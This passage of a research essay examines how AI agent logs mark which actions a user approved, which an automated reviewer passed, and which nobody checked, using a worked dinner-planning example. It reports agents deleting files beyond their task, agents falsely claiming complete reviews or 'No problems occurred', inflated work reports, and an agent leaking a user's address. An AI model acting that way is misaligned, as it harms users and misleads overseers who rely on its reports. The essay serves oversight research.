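Users' agents may also deal with strangers. Michael and Roesner cite a Guardian report from September 2026 that Meta's consumer agent, Muse, gave out a user's home address without permission and a buyer came to his house. An unmarked message can cause harm that a sandbox around the user's files would not prevent.

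### One blank across several products

The table compares the displays. "No mark" means that the company's documentation describes no mark or that Michael and Roesner saw none. A dash means that they reported no such case.

| Product and date | Approved by the user | Passed by a reviewer | Denied by a reviewer | Exempt or never checked | Closest scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode (about August 2026 or later) | Prompt, mainly under the user's own rules | No mark | Notification and list, with exceptions | No mark | Flag-only |
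| Codex with automatic review (undated) | Prompt for some app access | No mark | List of up to ten | No mark | Flag-only |
| Claude chatbot, "Needs approval" (May–July 2026) | Prompt | No mark | – | – | Flag-only |
| ChatGPT, chat mode (May–June 2026) | Prompt every time | – | Refusal in the chat | – | Full marking, for actions with a setting |
| ChatGPT, agent mode (May–June 2026) | No prompt | – | – | No mark | None |

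None of these products appears to give passed actions a badge, so none uses pass-only or two-sided marking. ChatGPT's chat mode comes closest to full marking, but only until the user answers the prompt.

The meaning of a missing prompt also varies among coding agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) compared the default rules of six of them. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot asked before changing a file in the user's project, while Codex, OpenCode and Cursor did not. (Claude Code's default has since changed.) When an edit appeared without a prompt, users of the first three could infer that they had approved such edits earlier, but users of the other three could infer only that the file was in the project.

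### Reports of damaged files

Zhong and colleagues also collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where users report software faults, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a government database of security flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 pointed out a weakness without showing any effect.

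User review, or the lack of it, played a part in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without approving each one, and in 31 the user had to answer an uninformative prompt. Some reports fall into both groups. Faults in the products' own protections contributed to 218 reports and mistakes by the model to 168, so user review was the least common of the three causes.

One of the reports shows how a permission given for one task can lead to harm long afterwards, during another. A Cursor user switched off deletion protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project without prompting the user, because the protection was still off.

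Zhong and colleagues explain that approval prompts show the command an agent wants to run, not what the command will do to the user's files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script can look routine even though the script contains code the user has never seen. This is a reason to be careful with a mark reading "approved by user", because a colleague who later sees it in a log might assume that the user had understood the consequences.

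Agents' own accounts were often no better. In 68% of the reports that showed how the agent reacted, the agent carried on as if nothing were wrong. One agent claimed "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. A reader who takes "done" in a log as evidence of success can easily be misled by such accounts.

A collection of complaints cannot show how often agents damage files, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without trouble. It also cannot be used to rank products. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Cursor in 37, but the difference may only reflect how many people use each one and where they complain. Harm that nobody noticed is mostly missing too, because the collection depends on people noticing. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether and when the user noticed, the user noticed immediately in 83%. The victim never found out in 8%, and those reports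 came from security researchers.

The count of 80 has the same limitation: it means little unless we know how common automatic approval was. Automatic approval played a part in 28% of the reports, and Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode in mid-2026. If that share held for all 13 products in the collection since 2024, reports of damage would be hardly more common among people who had switched the prompts off. The two figures cover different products and years, so this comparison proves nothing about the risk.

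Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, and the comparison leaves out unflagged sessions, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work people did in each mode.

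The main limitation of Zhong and colleagues' collection for studying unmarked actions is that it records what happened to files but seldom what people believed beforehand. A user who turned off all prompts may have knowingly accepted the risk, rather than assumed from a missing signal that someone had checked. Zhong and colleagues think many users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts.

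### The 93% approval rate

The widely repeated figure that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts comes from an Anthropic engineering post on auto mode that was online by late March 2026. In August, the company put the rate at 97%. It has used both figures to argue that people approve prompts out of habit.

The approval rate alone can't establish that. Suppose an agent raises 1,000 prompts, and 20 of them concern dangerous actions. A careful user might refuse all 20, plus 50 harmless ones because they wanted the work done differently. A user who paid no attention might refuse 70 at random and stop only one or two of the dangerous ones. Both would have an approval rate of 93%.

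Other evidence does suggest that attention fades. In Anthropic's test with paid participants, people refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The company also reports that users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes but 3% of single permission requests. People are evidently willing to push back when an agent asks about its whole approach, though many of these rejections are probably requests for changes rather than safety decisions, since the button for rejecting a plan reads "No, keep planning".

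The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret, because users help decide which prompts they see. By June 2026, 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Each choice removes future prompts from the count, so the approval rate could change even if nobody became more or less careful.

Even if every approval were thoughtless, the figure would describe only actions that raised a prompt, because Anthropic has no click to count when an action runs without one. Two users with identical approval rates could also differ in how much they trust unprompted actions. One might approve everything because they believe the product has already screened out anything dangerous, and trust unprompted actions for the same reason. Another might approve everything because they plan to review the changes afterward, and trust nothing until then.

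Some users do seem closer to the second type. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62.6% of practitioners doubted whether agents were really taking the actions they claimed to take. Only 47.7% of those asked about permissions said they read the requests carefully. One of the practitioners interviewed had approved an action expecting one thing and then watched the agent do another. People can therefore approve prompts without reading them carefully and still distrust what they don't see.

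Records of what users do after an action has run would be better evidence of how they interpret a missing prompt than any approval rate. Claude Code, for example, has a mode that applies file edits without a prompt, which Anthropic recommends to people who want to review the changes later. Such records could show how often these users open the changes, and whether they do so less when other actions in the session raised prompts.

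## Which marking designs avoid false assurance

Suppose a user asks an agent to organize a club's annual dinner, and the agent takes 40 actions. The user approves six: a 200-euro restaurant deposit and five emails to suppliers. An automatic reviewer passes ten messages to guests. The other 24 are unchecked: 18 searches and file reads, three edits to the guest list, two calendar deletions and one upload of the guest list to the restaurant's website. The upload went through an add-on that the permission system doesn't cover.

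### The same 40 actions under four designs

| | Flag-only | Pass-only | Two-sided | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 actions the user approved | Blank | "Reviewed" | "Reviewed" | "Approved by you" |
| 10 actions the reviewer passed | Blank | "Reviewed" | "Reviewed" | "Passed by reviewer" |
| 24 actions nobody checked | Blank | Blank | Blank | "Not reviewed" |
| Marks needed | 0 | 16 | 16 | 40 |
| What a user could wrongly conclude | All 40 passed a check | The 24 failed a check | The 24 are fine because nothing flagged them | The 24 are dangerous |

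Under flag-only marking, the finished log doesn't show the six approval prompts. At the rates in the earlier worked example, a user who believes that all 40 actions passed a check would expect about 0.9 unsafe actions in the log. The expected number is actually 2.8, including 2.4 among the 24 actions that nobody checked. Even 2.8 is probably too low, because it assumes that the user's six approvals are as reliable as the reviewer's.

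As in the Lisbon example, the pass-only and two-sided logs look the same because no action failed a check.

### How the designs do on four tests

A good design should make it easy to notice which actions passed a check and which were never checked. It should also stay readable over long runs and not make users distrust sound actions. No published experiment compares the four designs in an agent's log, so no verdict below rests on a direct test. "Analogy" means the evidence comes from experiments on other material or displays, and "reasoning" means the verdict follows from the design itself.

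| Design | Separates unchecked from passed? | Will people notice? | Readable over long runs? | Avoids needless distrust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag-only | No (reasoning) | There is nothing to notice (reasoning) | Yes (reasoning) | Yes (analogy) |
| Pass-only | Yes, but mixes unchecked with failed (reasoning) | Often not (analogy) | Mostly (reasoning) | No (analogy) |
| Two-sided | Yes, for users who know the rule (analogy) | Often not (analogy) | Mostly (reasoning) | Not entirely (analogy) |
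| Full | Yes (reasoning) | Probably, at first (analogy) | No, with a mark on every row (analogy) | Unclear (analogy) |

The case for full marking rests mainly on the second test. Psychologists have long known that people detect something present more readily than something absent, and *Making Absence Visible* (2026) adds that judgments of absence are slower and less confident. In experiments summarized in *Missing Product Information Doesn't Bother Consumers as Much as It Should*, shoppers were too forgiving of information that sellers had withheld. Even people who notice the gap may not suspect a reason for it unless something flags it strongly. The dinner log also has more blanks than badges, 24 to 16, so a blank would look normal.

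Two-sided marking comes close to full marking in theory and needs 24 fewer marks. However, it depends on users remembering what a blank means, and about one person in six got this wrong in the second headline experiment. The last column reads "not entirely" because people in that experiment also became less willing to share true headlines that had no stamp.

Pass-only marking causes the most needless distrust. Most of the online shoppers who noticed a missing padlock refused to order. Under pass-only marking, a careful user has good reason to be wary of a missing mark, because it could mean a failed check.

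Full marking makes logs too long. Agent users in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found ordinary logs wordy and repetitive even without review marks, and one said that after missing a point "it's hard for me to go back". Adding forty labels, 24 of them identical, would make this worse. Most of the additions below are meant to keep the information in full marking while showing fewer marks.

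### Coverage statements

The easiest addition is one line at the top of the log, "16 of 40 actions reviewed", which corrects the belief that someone checked everything. A user of the flag-only log who knew this figure and how good the checks were would give each action a 93% chance of being safe, which is right on average.

But that user still couldn't tell the upload from a message that had passed review. Someone with time to open five lines would have no idea which five to choose. The urn experiment suggests that users need the rule for choosing what to check, and a breakdown by kind of action comes closer to giving it:

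```
Payments   1 of 1 reviewed       Edits       0 of 3 reviewed
Messages   15 of 15 reviewed     Deletions   0 of 2 reviewed
Uploads    0 of 1 reviewed       Reads       0 of 18 reviewed
```

Without the breakdown, the total can also mislead. If the agent had made 58 searches and reads instead of 18, total coverage would have fallen from 40% to 20%, but the dinner would have been hardly any riskier.

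The second headline experiment again comes closest to testing such a statement, since its instructions gave a coverage figure of 75%. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* cites the result as a sign that the implied truth effect persists even when the labeling policy is explained. That is fair, but the result doesn't show that coverage statements are useless, because a figure of 75% is a good reason to trust unmarked headlines and the experiment had no labeled group that went without the figure. A statement that only 40% of actions were reviewed might well lower trust, which would be easy to test.

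An accurate coverage figure can also mislead if the reviewer saw too little of each action. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes whether a log records an action from whether it keeps enough detail to reconstruct what happened. Its example is a log that records a database request but not the query or the data returned. Similarly, if the reviewer of the dinner messages saw only "send message" and the guest's name, without the text, "15 of 15 reviewed" would be true, but a user who relied on the review to catch a wrong date would be falsely assured.

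### Who checked, and what they checked

Marking 16 lines "reviewed" doesn't distinguish the user's approvals from the automatic reviewer's, although the two were far from equal in Anthropic's test with paid participants. Wang and colleagues note that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, so "approved by you" can be weak assurance. Separate marks would at least remind users which decisions were their own.

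It is less clear that users would give each reviewer the right weight. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) reports an experiment that attributed warnings on social media posts to other users, the platform, fact-checkers or AI. All the warnings lowered trust in false posts, and those attributed to AI lowered it slightly more than the rest. This is mildly encouraging for automatic reviewers, but people might treat an AI's approval quite differently from its warnings.

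What the reviewer checked probably matters more than the reviewer's identity. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that announced "All clean" after running a formatting tool. The tool's summary showed only that it had run a check, and a later run found a formatting error. Readers can likewise take a badge as proof that nothing is wrong, so the badge on the dinner messages should state what was checked, for example "within your request; dates not checked".

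Public descriptions of agents often leave this information out. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public sources, including papers, benchmarks and engineering notes. Of these, 37 clearly described monitoring or traces, but the paper notes that a record of an agent's call doesn't show who authorized it or whether anyone independently checked the result.

### Grouping and singling out

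Grouping the unchecked actions under one heading would replace 24 labels with one. But a heading such as "24 routine actions, not reviewed" would hide the upload among 18 harmless reads. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' displays, listing every step overwhelmed people, while summarizing the steps hid errors. Grouping actions by consequence (reads, edits, deletions, uploads) should work better, but this is an inference that nobody has tested with review marks.

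A more selective design would mark only the unchecked actions with serious consequences. In the dinner log, these are the upload and the two deletions. The other 37 lines would stay blank, and a blank would mean that the action either passed its check or was unchecked and low-risk. That is a much better reason for trust than a blank in an ordinary flag-only design provides.

Real logs might need more marks than this. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested a gate that prompts the user about actions that are hard to reverse or that might send out data the agent has read. In a replay of 1,209 ordinary recorded runs, the gate would have prompted the user about 1,904 of 8,761 actions, or 22%. At that rate, about five of the 24 unchecked actions would carry a mark.

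Users seem to care more about some kinds of action than others, which gives this design some support. The students in *Assistant or Actor?* rated five tasks on five-point scales. Sending an email to a professor got the lowest trust (3.10) and the strongest wish for the agent to ask first (4.65). Checking an assignment before submission had higher stakes but did not get the same reaction. This may be because students can't take back a sent email and the professor sees it. But the study had only 20 computer science students and one task of each kind, so it can't separate the effects of those two features from the effects of everything else about the email.

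Letting users choose which kinds of action to mark would probably bring back most of the clutter. When Yan's participants set rules for four kinds of action, they picked "ask" for 114 of 140 rules.

Software has to decide which actions count as consequential, and it will make mistakes. Yan built a classifier that reads a tool's name and description. Its label for the main type of action matched people's for 90 of 100 unfamiliar tools, including some chosen for their ambiguity. If such a classifier misclassified the add-on's upload as a read, the selective design would leave the worst of the 24 actions unmarked, and the user would have more reason than before to trust that action. The design should therefore mark actions the classifier can't place by default, though this won't catch the ones it confidently misclassifies.

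### Showing what can be undone

Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission prompts could show whether the user can recover from an action, and a log could do the same. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for a full recovery. Someone must have recorded the earlier state, the user must be able to restore it alone, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. The upload fails the last condition because the staff would still know the guests' names after the file was deleted from the restaurant's website.

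Many actions fail at least one condition. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools into five classes, and of the 203 that do more than read, they put 115 in the least recoverable class. These ratings are drafts and probably too lenient. One of the two researchers rated 148 of the tools again with an AI's help. Only 75 of the new ratings matched the originals, and 67 of the other 73 put the tool in a less recoverable class.

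Marking an edit "can be undone" may also give false assurance. In tests, restoring a saved copy of a file also erased whatever other people had added since. If the club's treasurer had added two guests to the list after the agent's edits, clicking "undo" would remove them too. Merging the two versions kept later changes in separate paragraphs, but someone still had to sort out overlapping changes.

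An undo mark also doesn't show whether anyone checked the action. Users might even read it as a kind of approval and put off looking until it is too late to recover. No study seems to have tested this, so it would be safer to show the two facts side by side than to replace one with the other. With all of these additions, the dinner log might look like this:

```
40 actions: 6 approved by you, 10 passed by reviewer, 24 not reviewed

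NOT REVIEWED
  Uploaded guest list to restaurant site     cannot be undone
  Deleted 2 calendar entries                 can be restored for 30 days
  Edited guest list 3 times                  earlier copy saved
  18 searches and file reads                 nothing changed

APPROVED BY YOU
  Paid 200 euros to restaurant
  Sent 5 emails to suppliers

PASSED BY REVIEWER (within your request; dates not checked)
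  Sent 10 messages to guests
```

This is still full marking, because every action has a visible state, but it uses three headings instead of 40 labels. It lists the unchecked actions first, with the worst at the top. Each part has some argument for it, but the combination is untested.

### Marks from recorded events

Asking an agent which of its actions someone had checked seems like a bad way to produce an interface's marks, judging by recent measurements of agents' reports.

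Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues gave 12 models five file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). Each set of files was small enough for the model to take in at once, and the instructions asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 52.8% of those runs it claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read something from every file.

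The researchers found this by working out coverage from the record of tool calls. They counted a file as covered if the agent had received even one line unique to that file, so the true gaps were larger. The result is also relevant to automatic reviewers, which are usually language models too. A reviewer that gets ten guest messages in one batch and answers "all ten reviewed" may have skipped some, so the interface should count a message as reviewed only if there is a record of the reviewer opening it.

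Agents' reports also leave out most of the work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the final report with the log in thousands of real coding sessions and found that the report mentioned about one action in eleven. At that rate, a report on the dinner would mention about four of the 40 actions. The method exaggerates the gap somewhat because it matches each claim to at most one action, so if the agent made three edits, "updated the guest list" would cover only one. But a model that saw only the report could reconstruct only about a fifth of the log. Users often want a short summary, but it can't supply a state for every action.

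The errors also tend to make the agent's work look better than it was. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* collected 339 unfaithful claims, and 69.3% of them overstated the success of the task.

The alternative is for the permission system to log each decision about an action, including the exact action, who or what made the decision, the result and the time. The interface then matches these entries to the actions that ran and labels any action without an entry "not reviewed", so a missing record can't appear as a blank that looks like approval. The entry must also match what the agent finally did. If the user approves an email to the florist and the agent then changes the recipient, the approval no longer applies. The approval screen designed by Hossain and colleagues checks again when this happens.

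Records kept by software can still be wrong. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examined 2,334 public records of agents working on airline customer-service tasks. In 68% of them, the list of the agent's actions included some it had never taken, because the grading software had replayed the correct solution and added those steps to the same list. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools, yet the list showed the whole correct sequence. The paper concludes that a log is evidence about an agent "only if the pipeline records who wrote each line". For the dinner log, this means recording whether the user, the agent, the reviewer or some other program produced each entry.

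### An approval screen built around consequences

Hossain and colleagues ran the closest user test of these ideas, though they tested approval prompts rather than finished logs. Their screen shows the user's original restriction word for word and the exact action about to run, without indicating whether the action is allowed. A single statement, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows," combines that action with the relevant earlier steps. The screen links each part of the statement to the recorded events behind it and marks any missing evidence as missing.

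In the dinner example, suppose the user had asked the agent not to share phone numbers, and one of the unchecked edits had added them to the guest list. A "Not reviewed" label beside the upload would show that nobody had checked it, but not why that mattered. A consequence statement would show why, for example "This file contains phone numbers copied from the membership records."

People approved fewer unsafe requests with the screen than with a full log, but the difference may have been due to chance. The median decision took 33.2 seconds with the screen, 38.6 with the log and 16.3 with a plain prompt. Showing good evidence therefore roughly doubled the time per decision, which is practical for six approvals but not for 40. The screen was no safer than the log when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, and people approved 7 of 30 such requests with either display.

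People's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with Hossain and colleagues' consequence screen than with the log, whereas Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' clearer display made people more confident in wrong answers. This may be because the clearer display showed verdicts as check marks, while the consequence screen showed recorded evidence and left the verdict to the user. The two studies also differed in tasks, participants and much else, so this is only a hypothesis. If it is right, a "passed" mark should come with a link to what the reviewer saw.

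### "Not reviewed" on most rows will soon mean nothing

Habituation is the most serious practical objection to full marking, because people stop seeing warnings that appear too often. Google marked unencrypted pages in stages partly for this reason. The label would appear on 24 of 40 rows in the dinner log, and on 9,280 of 10,000 in OpenAI's snapshot of its own coding agent. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were unsafe, and the researchers expect habituation to become the main risk where unsafe requests are rare, as they are in ordinary use.

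A user who ignores a "not reviewed" label trusts the action only as much as they would in a log without marks. The label doesn't help that user, but it doesn't create false assurance either, which partly answers the objection that people ignore labels. An ignored label is also less of a burden than an ignored prompt because it doesn't require a click.

The greater danger is that users who learn to skip a column of gray labels will also skip the one red flag in it. That seems a good reason not to repeat the label on every row. It is a weaker reason to avoid a single heading over a sorted list, although people can learn to ignore headings too. No study has followed users of such a log for weeks.

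### Explicit marks may alarm people

*When Facebook, Twitter flag posts as 'unverified,' readers listen* (2021) reports University of Kansas research in which labels such as "unverified" or "suspicious" made people more skeptical of an article. A user who was equally alarmed by all 24 unchecked actions in the dinner log would waste a lot of time, since about 22 of them are probably sound. Showing more information may cause a similar problem even without warning labels. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people approved harmless requests least often (85.8%) with the consequence screen.

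Some of this distrust is justified, because an unchecked action in the worked example is about four times as likely to be unsafe as one that passed. The comparison with social media may also exaggerate the problem. Platforms mark only a few selected posts "unverified", so readers sensibly infer that something about those posts looked wrong. An agent's log would mark every unchecked action "not reviewed", which gives users no reason to single out any one of them.

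Adding a reason to the label could calm users, but they have good grounds to relax only if the reason is relevant to the risk, for example "search only, nothing changed".

### Limits and undo may protect people better than labels

The evidence mostly supports this objection. Hossain and colleagues also used the monitor behind their screen as a gate that blocks suspicious actions without asking anyone. They tested it with two small language models, each in 120 runs that contained malicious instructions. The gate reduced the number of runs with unauthorized actions from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. It also stopped four legitimate runs out of 120 for each model. People with the consequence screen still approved about a quarter of unsafe requests. The two tests used different cases, so their results aren't directly comparable, but a developer choosing between a gate and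 labels should probably build the gate.

Most developers can use both a gate and labels, and labels could help when the gate lacks the information to decide. When Hossain and colleagues gave the monitor incomplete records and had the gate block anything uncertain, the share of legitimate runs that finished fell to 76.7%, and unauthorized actions still got through in 8 of 120 malicious runs. They suggest sending the user uncertain cases with a description of the missing evidence, which is close to a "not reviewed" label with a reason.

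Limits also don't prevent harm that an agent does within them. Practitioners told Salerno and colleagues about agents that did more than expected while staying in their permitted workspace. A rule confining the agent to the dinner folder would not stop it from removing a guest from the list.

Undo has a different weakness, since someone has to notice the mistake first. In the dinner log, the upload most needs a gate because nobody can take it back, while a saved copy protects the three edits reasonably well. A label would help most with the two deletions, because the user has 30 days to restore the calendar entries but has to know they are gone.
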